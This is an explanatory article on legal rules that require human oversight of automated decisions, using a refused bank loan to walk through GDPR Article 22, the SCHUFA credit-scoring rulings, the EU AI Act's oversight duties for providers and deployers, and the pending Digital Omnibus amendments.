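# Legal mandates for human oversight of high-risk automated decisions

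## What is a legal mandate for human oversight?

A legal mandate for human oversight is a rule that gives a person some part in a decision that software makes, or helps to make, about someone else. Such rules exist for loans, jobs, welfare benefits, medical treatment and insurance cover. Some require the bank, employer or hospital using the software to have a person make the decision, while others require only that a person be able to step in. Discussions of oversight also tend to include rules on giving reasons for decisions, which an organisation can satisfy without a human reviewer.

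### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan. Software uses the applicant's data to estimate how likely they are to repay. The estimate falls below the bank's cut-off, so an employee's screen shows "refuse". The employee clicks to approve the refusal, and the applicant gets a rejection letter.

Two organisations affect how well the employee at that screen can oversee the software. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The bank, which uses the software under its own authority, is the deployer. (A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both.) The provider decides what the employee can see, such as a bare score or the figures behind it. The bank chooses the employee, sets how many files they must get through in an hour, and determines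 whether they can disagree with the software without getting into trouble. A good choice by one organisation does not make up for a bad choice by the other, because even a well-trained employee can do little with a bare score.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses causation to determine whether a person is part of an automated decision. A human in the loop is someone whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision. A human on the loop watches a system that produces decisions by itself, and can stop, change or override them. The paper compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. The two arrangements are adjacent levels on an influential scale of automation from 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level six, the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer goes ahead. These adjacent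 levels can produce opposite results when the employee is off sick, because a bank that requires approval sends out no refusals that day, while a bank that only allows time for a veto sends out all of them.

People on the loop can also act at different times. A supervisor at the bank might watch refusals as they come up and halt one, review last week's refusals and have the cut-off changed, or set limits in advance, such as no automatic refusal where income data are missing. Baum and Laux count all of this as being on the loop, but only a supervisor who can halt a refusal before it takes effect can change the result for the current applicant, while changing the cut-off after a weekly review helps later applicants.

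The employee in the example is in the loop, since no letter goes out without the click, but that doesn't make the employee an overseer. Baum and Laux don't count someone as an overseer if they must click "approve" on every decision and do so without judging the case. European data protection authorities take a similar view. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines of 2018, under which a decision is still based solely on automated processing if someone routinely applies machine-made profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch authority, equates "solely" with the absence of meaningful human intervention. A solely automated decision is therefore one that an organisation reaches with no meaningful human involvement, and the refused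 loan may well be one despite the click.

An employee may approve refusals without looking at them because of a lack of time or automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, addressed this bias in a 2025 paper. *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that the EDPS considers it a myth that automation leaves human judgment untouched. The EDPS also lists as a myth the belief that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations, because most of them cannot judge their own limits. The second point matters for a bank that plans to have staff review only the cases that the software flags as difficult.

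Baum and Laux also worry about the effects of long use. They describe a clinician who, after years of working with software that warns of dangerous changes in intensive care patients, has come to see danger much as the software's models represent it. Even when the clinician overrides an alert, that judgment is not fully independent of the system. The argument rests on an imagined case rather than a measurement, but it applies just as well to a loan officer who has seen ten thousand scores.

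### Five kinds of duty

Lawmakers have responded to cases like this one in at least five ways. The differences matter because a bank that meets one duty may still breach another.

A law can forbid organisations to leave the decision to software alone. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions. Article 22 is worded as a right, but regulators and the EU's Court of Justice read it as a prohibition. Unless an exception applies, the bank in the example complies only if the employee played a real part in the refusal.

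Another approach is to permit the software but require that people can oversee it. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do this for high-risk systems, which the Act subjects to strict requirements because of their purpose or the product they belong to. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer must assign competent people to do so. Neither article forbids software from refusing loans by itself. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, credit assessment is among the uses with the 2027 date.

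Baum and Laux think the AI Act's approach can protect people better than Article 22 does. They argue that Article 22, as worded, is about whether a human was present in the decision chain, which a perfunctory click can satisfy, whereas "effective" oversight under Article 14 requires someone with the preparation and means to intervene. They also argue that legal oversight is inherently a role on the loop. That seems too simple, because Article 14 itself requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before the deployer may act on it. The authorities' reading of "solely" also closes much of the gap that Baum and Laux see in Article 22. Their central point still holds for the loan, where a bank could add more clicks without anybody looking at the file.

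A right to human review after the decision lets an applicant ask for a person to reconsider a decision that software has made and that has already taken effect. Article 22(3) of the GDPR also requires such review on request for solely automated decisions that a bank may take because they are necessary for a contract or because the applicant has explicitly consented. The United Kingdom relies more heavily on this approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely replaced the general prohibition in the British version of Article 22 with safeguards that include human review. Such a right only helps applicants who use it, and an applicant who doesn't know that software refused the loan has little reason to ask for a human.

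A duty to give reasons is useful to applicants, but it is not a human oversight rule. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the main reasons for the refusal, and a lender may not simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender sends these reasons in an adverse action notice or, if the applicant asks, after it. Software can pick out the reasons and print the letter, so the bank in the example would be in the same position under this rule if no employee had clicked anything.

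Lastly, a law can reserve the decision for a person with a particular qualification. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine for a health insurer that a treatment is not medically necessary. Software may still help prepare the decision. Article 22 doesn't require a particular licence or profession, so a bank can meet it with any employee who has the authority and competence to change the result.

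| Kind of duty | Example | Applies from | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on decisions by software alone | GDPR, Article 22(1) | 25 May 2018 | Has real influence before the decision takes effect |
| Duty to design and staff a system for oversight | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 (listed uses such as credit assessment); 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) | Monitors the system and can intervene |
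| Right to human review after the decision | GDPR, Article 22(3) | 25 May 2018 | Reconsiders the case if the applicant asks |
| Duty to give reasons | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, rule on reasons for refusal | 23 March 1977 | None needed |
| Decision reserved for a qualified person | California's SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | Takes the decision |

From December 2027, a bank in the EU that uses scoring software will have to meet the requirements in the first three rows at once. It would comply with the ban if an employee had real influence over each refusal. The bank would still have to show that it had chosen and trained that employee properly, and its supplier would have to show that the software gave the employee what they needed to oversee it.

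### Where the idea comes from

Legal mandates for human oversight date back to at least the 1970s. The French parliament finished work on a data protection law in December 1977. The law is dated 6 January 1978 and was fully in force from 1 January 1980, according to the first report of the CNIL, the authority it created. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from using automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality, even as an aid, in decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. Public authorities and private bodies, such as banks, could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

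Few countries followed at first. In *Minding the machine*, a close reading of the European rules, Bygrave (2000) finds similar provisions only in Portugal's law of 1991 and Spain's of 1992. The idea spread with the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 required member states to pass laws giving every person the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The GDPR replaced the Directive in 2018, and its Article 22 succeeded Article 15.

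The worry behind these mandates was that organisations would judge people by machine-made profiles. In its first proposal, in 1990, the European Commission warned that decisions based solely on a person's "data shadow" would deprive people of any influence over what powerful institutions decided about them. In its amended proposal of 1992, it added a concern about the officials and employees who make the decisions. The Commission wrote that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias, though not by that name, and it somewhat weakens the case for human involvement as a remedy. If people defer to the machine, adding a person will not do much unless something else about the arrangement changes.

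Bygrave reports that in 1992 the Commission saw no difficulty with a bank granting loans solely on an automated score. If the score was negative, the bank could protect the applicant by withholding its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The Commission also rejected a European Parliament proposal to let people consent to automated decisions, reasoning that a job-seeker, for example, does not deal with an employer on equal terms. The GDPR now allows such decisions with explicit consent.

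Bygrave was sceptical of how much Article 15 could do. The right applied only if several conditions were all met (a decision, significant effects, solely automated processing, an evaluation of somebody's personal aspects). It didn't cover a cash machine refusing money because the account was empty, since an account balance is not a judgment of character, but it did cover an automated refusal based on the customer's payment history. Member states could also choose how to implement it. Belgium enacted a prohibition, while Norway, which was not a member state but followed the Directive, gave people a right that they had to invoke themselves. If somebody invoked it, Bygrave thought, the organisation only had to review its criteria critically and could keep them. On that reading, Article 15 was closer to a right to later review than to a ban.

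### What the person is for

Lawmakers have given several reasons for wanting a person involved. The most obvious is to catch errors, and the AI Act's oversight duties serve this purpose when they aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Another is to protect dignity. The French law of 1978 opens with the principle that computing must not harm human identity, and Bygrave suggests that being judged by a machine can sometimes be an insult in itself. A third reason is accountability. The Commission's remark about abdicating responsibility reflects the concern that somebody should have to answer for the decision. A fourth is to give people a chance to be heard. The 1995 Directive listed arrangements that let people put their point of view as an example of a suitable safeguard, and Bygrave argues that this view must reach those responsible before they make a final decision.

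In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles that a human might play. They split correction into catching errors, adapting a general recommendation to the situation, and countering bias. Other roles include resilience, where a person takes over when the system fails, and justification, where a person gives reasons that make the result more acceptable to those it affects. Crootof and her coauthors criticize lawmakers for adding a human without deciding which of these roles the human should fill, and they recommend regulating the whole system of person and machine.

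The loan example shows why that matters. The employee who clicks "approve" gives the bank a name to put on each refusal, which looks like accountability, but the click catches no errors and gives the applicant no hearing. An analyst who watches refusal rates across the whole country may find a broken data feed that has harmed thousands of people, which someone handling one file at a time is unlikely to notice, but no applicant gets to speak to the analyst. An appeals officer who phones everyone who complains gives them a hearing, but will miss the errors that nobody complains about. In Bygrave's example of such an error, an applicant is pleased with the loan the software offers, unaware that a fuller look at their circumstances would have earned them a larger loan on better terms.

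The purposes can also conflict. If the software is right more often than the bank's staff, a reviewer the bank appoints to protect dignity may make the decisions less accurate, and Article 22 has no rule for whether dignity or accuracy should take priority. How much any of this should concern a lawmaker depends partly on the stakes. In 1992 the Commission wanted the share of human judgment to rise with the danger to the individual. A May checklist from the EDPS (2026) similarly recommends formal, fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter oversight where it is low.

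## When does the GDPR forbid a decision made by software alone?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for that person or affects them to a similar degree. If any condition is not met, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. If all three are met, the decision is forbidden unless one of the article's three exceptions applies.

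### What the article covers

The GDPR does not define "decision". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about German credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave the word a broad meaning and concluded that even the result of a calculation can be a decision. It relied partly on recital 71, one of the explanatory passages before the GDPR's articles, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Article 22(1) does not require the decision to be unfavourable. On its wording, software that grants a loan by itself has made a decision with legal effects, because the customer is now bound by a contract.

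The 1995 Directive covered only processing that evaluated someone's personal aspects, whereas Article 22(1) of the GDPR refers to "automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, economic situation, reliability or performance at work. Credit scoring is a standard example. The word "including" suggests that the article also covers simpler rules, such as software that rejects every applicant under 21. But recital 71 still describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects", so a lender could argue that a bare age limit doesn't evaluate any. Drivers for Uber and Ola have gone to court over the separate question of how much a person must do before the processing stops being solely automated.

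A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by cancelling a contract or stopping a welfare benefit. A refused loan usually changes no existing right, since nobody is entitled to a loan, but it can affect the applicant just as badly. The EU guidelines of 2018 also treat decisions about access to jobs, education and health services as having effects this serious. An online shop's automated choice of which shoes to advertise normally falls outside the article.

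### A ban or a right to object?

Because Article 22(1) is worded as a right, lawyers long disagreed about what a bank had to do to comply. Some thought it worked like the right to object to direct marketing, so the bank could let software refuse loans until an applicant objected. Others thought the bank could not let software refuse loans at all unless an exception applied. Which reading is correct matters most to applicants who never find out that software refused them.

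The article's wording and position support the view that people must invoke the right. The article is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, alongside other rights that people must exercise themselves, such as the right to see their data. The exceptions support the opposite view, that the rule applies even when nobody invokes it. One exception requires the person's explicit consent, which would be an odd requirement if the bank could make the same decision about anyone who didn't object. People whose cases fall under the consent or contract exception can also ask for a human to intervene, so these exceptions would change little if the main rule gave people only that same right.

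The CJEU settled the matter in a single paragraph of its 2023 judgment, holding that Article 22(1) contains a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation that no exception covers therefore breaks the law with its first automated refusal, whether or not the applicant complains. The judges took their reading from the opinion of the Advocate General, the Court's independent adviser in the case, and did not discuss the arguments for the other reading.

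### The exceptions and what they cost

A bank may let software decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. In the strictest sense, software is never necessary for a loan, because bank employees made loan decisions long before it existed. The 2018 guidelines set a less strict test. An organisation should show that no less intrusive method would work, and the volume of decisions can be a reason, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. A small bank with twenty loan applications a day would struggle to justify automation by volume.

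EU or national law can also authorise solely automated decisions, for example to monitor fraud and tax evasion (Recital 71). Such a law must contain suitable safeguards, and in the 2023 judgment the CJEU said what they must include. The organisation has to use appropriate statistical procedures, keep the risk of errors low, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. The person must be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the decision. This goes further than Article 22(3), which lists those last three rights only for the contract and consent exceptions. National parliaments can't use the exception to loosen the rest of the GDPR, because the processing must still follow the general principles in Article 5 and have a legal basis under Article 6.

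The last exception is explicit consent. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, so a bank that accepts loan applications only through its software has a weak case that applicants freely consented. The bank has a stronger case if applicants can choose between an instant answer from the software and a slower one from an employee.

The bank still has duties when an exception applies. Suppose its software lawfully refuses an applicant under the contract exception, and the applicant objects that the software left out a second income. The bank must let the applicant explain their side and contest the refusal, and it must have an employee review the case. The employee may still uphold the refusal. When the bank collects applicants' data, it must also tell them that it makes automated decisions, what logic those decisions involve and what the consequences may be. Applicants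 can ask for the same information later.

Article 22(4) sets a further limit for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. Even where an exception applies, organisations may base such decisions on these data only if the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases only with suitable safeguards. A life insurer whose software uses medical records to refuse cover therefore can't rely on the contract exception alone. Recital 71 adds that decisions made by software alone should not concern a child, but Article 22 itself contains no such rule.

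### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan based on how a group of people with similar characteristics has behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to sign contracts with.

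OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender might owe OQ an explanation but could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In October 2021 the Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be the decision.

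On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret the article. The judges found that the score fitted the broad meaning of "decision" and that calculating it was plainly automated profiling. They found that the score affected OQ significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court's factual findings, a consumer who applies to a bank for a loan with too low a score is refused "in almost all cases".

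The judges also argued that treating a score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection, because organisations could get around Article 22 by having one company score people and another refuse them. The Court therefore ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it automatically scores a person and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Lölfing and Boardman read the judgment as bringing preparatory acts within the article.

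Having a bank employee review applications does little to take the bank or SCHUFA outside the GDPR's ban if the employee rejects every applicant with a low score. If the employee weighs the applicant's income, savings and explanations, and often lends to people with low scores, the bank may no longer be drawing strongly on the score, and SCHUFA's calculation may no longer count as a decision under the GDPR.

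One objection is that the test is vague. The Court describes the lender's reliance on the score in three ways that are not equivalent: low scores lead to refusal in almost all cases, the score plays "a determining role", and the lender draws strongly on it. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, but also refuses a third of those with high scores because their income is too small. A low score then almost guarantees refusal, but a high score doesn't guarantee approval. Or suppose the bank feeds the score into its own model, where it counts for 40% of the result. The Court gave no percentage and no method of measuring reliance. A scoring company must also answer for conduct that it doesn't control, because the same score can be a decision or just a piece of information, depending on how the bank uses it.

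Another objection is that the CJEU did not investigate how German banks use scores. In this type of procedure the national court establishes the facts and the CJEU interprets the law, so the words "in almost all cases" rest on what the Wiesbaden court had found in a dispute about one woman's data. After the judgment SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. If that is right, much of its business falls outside the ruling. But SCHUFA and its customers have an obvious interest in saying so. Refusal rates for each range of scores would be much better evidence than either side's description.

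Despite both objections, the argument about the gap in protection is convincing where a lender follows the score. Together, the objections mean that the ruling decides fewer cases than its wording suggests, because a claimant first has to prove how the lender used the score.

The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The only national provision that court had identified was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which permits businesses to use a score if, among other things, the calculation follows a scientifically recognised statistical method and does not rely exclusively on address data. The court had serious doubts about this provision because it regulates how businesses use a score, not how an agency creates one. If Paragraph 31 were incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would therefore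 breach Article 22. Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* notes that non-financial companies use credit scores too, so the question also matters outside banking.

In February 2024 the German government tried to remove the doubt by proposing a new Paragraph 37a, which would have expressly allowed agencies to create scores but barred them from using certain data, including information from social networks and payments into and out of bank accounts. The bill lapsed in 2025, when an early election cut short the parliamentary term.

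### What explanation is owed

OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score, but the 2023 judgment did not settle how much SCHUFA had to tell her. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer not creditworthy enough.

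The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. In the loan example, the bank could write that the software would have approved the application if the applicant had earned €300 more a month, or had not missed two payments last year. The applicant could then check whether the figures were correct.

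The Court connected this explanation with the safeguards in Article 22(3). People can hardly state their view or contest a decision if they do not know what it was based on. An applicant who learns that the software counted two missed payments can send bank statements showing there were none, which also gives the employee reviewing the case something specific to examine.

An agency can no longer refuse to give an explanation just because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret. An agency that believes this must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's and decides how much to disclose. The Court also held that national law may not contain a general rule excluding access to such information. SCHUFA's answer to OQ in 2018 would not meet this standard, because SCHUFA itself decided what was too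 secret to disclose.

### Fines

Breaches of Article 22 can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The best-known fines over automated credit refusals have been far smaller. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a customer with a high regular income and a good credit rating. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring and would not comment on the individual case. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software turned down several credit card applicants with good credit ratings and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when they asked.

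In both cases the authority penalised the company for poor explanations and did not object to the use of software itself. A missing explanation is easier to prove than a lack of human involvement, because the applicant has the company's letter, while the company holds the evidence of what its employees did. Outside lending, the Italian authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because its couriers had no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest its algorithms' decisions, some of which excluded them from work.

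### The attempt to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Recital 38 of the proposal, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, would have clarified that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met". Courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly, so wording the rule as a permission with conditions could have helped organisations in borderline cases, even though a ban with exceptions can cover the same cases.

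The recital's other clarification would matter more in practice. It would let a bank treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the bank would have to choose the least intrusive, but it wouldn't have to compare them with a human decision. It could therefore automate every loan decision under the contract exception. Applicants would still have the right to ask for a human afterwards, but the ban would no longer guarantee that a person took part in the original decision.

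A reasonable argument for the change is that a human could make almost any decision in principle, so a strict reading of "necessary" leaves the contract exception with almost no use, and lawmakers presumably meant it to have one. The argument against it is that nearly all the decisions people worry about, such as those on loans, insurance and jobs, lead up to a contract. If the necessity test no longer limits which of them qualify, the exception covers most of what the article forbids. The 2018 guidelines avoid both problems by requiring the organisation to show why less intrusive methods would not work, though this gives banks less certainty.

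The proposal has to pass both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. The Council's first compromise draft, dated 20 February 2026, dropped the change. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of changes to the "architecture" of Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, which EDRi published in March, called the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making.

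The change returned within weeks. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April from the member state then chairing the Council, explains that several governments had asked for a compromise on Article 22. The new draft kept the prohibition, the reference to a right and the three exceptions. Recital 38 clarified "necessary", again stating that a decision need not be one that only software could take.

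Putting the clarification in a recital looks like a concession to the critics, since recitals are not binding by themselves. The concession may be small, because courts use recitals to interpret the articles. The CJEU relied heavily on recital 71 when it decided the SCHUFA case. A bank could cite recital 38 in the same way, and a judge would need a good reason to read "necessary" more strictly than the lawmakers said they meant it.

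The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, covers the position's changes on pseudonymised data, research, sensitive data and breach notices, but doesn't mention Article 22. The April wording of that article may still have changed, because the Council reversed itself on at least one other point. The April draft had deleted a proposed article on using personal data for AI, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the text approved in October contains it under a new number. A bank that hopes to rely on a looser contract exception should therefore check the Council's full text, document ST 14756/2026, which is linked in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

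Parliament had not adopted a position by late October. Its members had proposed 1,840 amendments to the package by the summer, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*. The lead negotiators wanted the committees to vote before February 2027, but there was no official date. The Paypers, citing the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, the centre-left has tried to keep the law as it is, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Once Parliament has a position, it will negotiate the final wording with the Council and the Commission.

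According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the original Article 22 remains in force in the EU for now. A bank that uses the contract exception must still be ready to explain to a regulator why its employees could not have made the decision.

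## What does the EU AI Act require of those who build and use high-risk systems?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act's oversight rules apply according to a system's purpose, so they also cover systems that only advise an employee. Article 14 sets out the provider's duties and Article 26 the deployer's. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act to postpone both articles but did not change their wording.

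### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the main duty, in paragraph 1. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them "effectively" for as long as they are in use. A thorough manual would not make up for a screen that hides information an overseer needs.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. For example, a provider that sells a credit score as one factor among several should expect some busy loan officers to rely on the score alone.

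Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must build measures into it, describe measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of credit-scoring software might program it to hold every refusal for an hour so that someone can stop it, and might instruct the bank to have a second employee check refusals of self-employed applicants.

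Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
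- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

For the loan officer, (a) might mean knowing that the supplier trained the software mostly on data about salaried people, so its scores for freelancers are less reliable. Under (c), the officer needs to know whether a score of 8% is the chance of default within a year or over the whole loan. An override button that needs the password of a manager who is never there would raise doubts about whether (d) is met. The stop button in (e) makes most sense for machines, but a bank can also switch off automatic refusals, provided it has another way to answer applicants.

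Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in those areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the waiver may remove the check where people need it most.

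Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override an output, but outside paragraph 5 it does not require a person to review or approve each one. A lender whose software refuses loans automatically could satisfy Article 14 by having a trained employee monitor the figures and be able to halt the process, if that were enough for the risks involved. Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid the refusals. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that even a bank with a well-informed overseer for each case could breach Article 22, because the CJEU considers how heavily the final decision relies on the credit score.

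### What the deployer must do

Article 26 first requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, including any oversight measures that the provider has described but not built into the system. If the instructions call for a second check on certain refusals, the bank has to arrange one. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the bank can decide how to organise its staff to do this.

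The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum hours of training and no maximum number of cases per person. "Support" presumably includes enough time, though the article doesn't mention time.

This duty is stricter than the Act's general rule on staff knowledge. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 it has only required them to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. A bank could meet this requirement with an online course that half its staff fail. But if the course taught what the job of overseeing a high-risk system requires, Article 26 would not allow the bank to put those who failed in charge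 of one.

Deployers must monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. A loan officer who notices that the software refuses almost everyone who has recently moved to the country can override individual refusals, but the bank must still act on the pattern. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

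EU financial law already requires banks to have internal controls, and a bank that complies with those rules counts as having met the AI Act's monitoring duty. Lawmakers presumably wanted to spare banks from running two monitoring systems for the same model. This concession does not cover the duty to assign competent people. It is less clear whether it covers the duties to warn and suspend, which are in the same subparagraph as the monitoring duty but go beyond monitoring.

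The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep them with the records that financial law requires. Article 12 of the Act requires logs from remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who checked a match, but it has no such rule for credit scoring. A credit-scoring log could therefore show the score and the time of the refusal, but not whether the employee opened the file. A bank that wants to prove its oversight was real will have to record more than the Act requires.

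Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that they are using it. An applicant should therefore learn about the software even if an employee made the decision. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, lenders that use credit-scoring systems, and life and health insurers that use AI for risk assessment and pricing. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. Since the July 2026 amendment, they can refer to or copy parts of any impact assessment they have already made under the GDPR.

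### Explanations and fines

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

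Article 86 will probably be used mainly in cases where a person took part in the decision. The GDPR right to information about an automated decision, which the CJEU interpreted in the Dun & Bradstreet case, covers only solely automated decisions. Under Article 86, a bank can't avoid explaining a refusal by showing that an employee reviewed it. But the article does not entitle the applicant to a second review. It also excludes most hospital patients whose doctors use AI in medical devices, because Article 86 and the duty to inform people apply only to the uses in Annex III.

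Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because Regulation 2026/1744 postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the article that determines which systems are high-risk, so an applicant probably cannot rely on the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the July 2026 amendment extended this lower limit to companies that have recently outgrown that category. Breaches of Articles 27 and 86 do not carry these fines, so the penalties for them depend largely on national law.

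National authorities do most of the enforcement. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. If an AI company sold a bank a lending assistant built on the company's own model, the AI Office would supervise the company and national authorities would supervise the bank.

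### Who can prevent automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They criticise it for placing the duty on the provider, although the bias arises when the deployer uses the system. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, lack of training, heavy workloads, complex tasks, unclear accountability and the way a screen presents information. Apart from the screen, most of these factors depend on the deployer.

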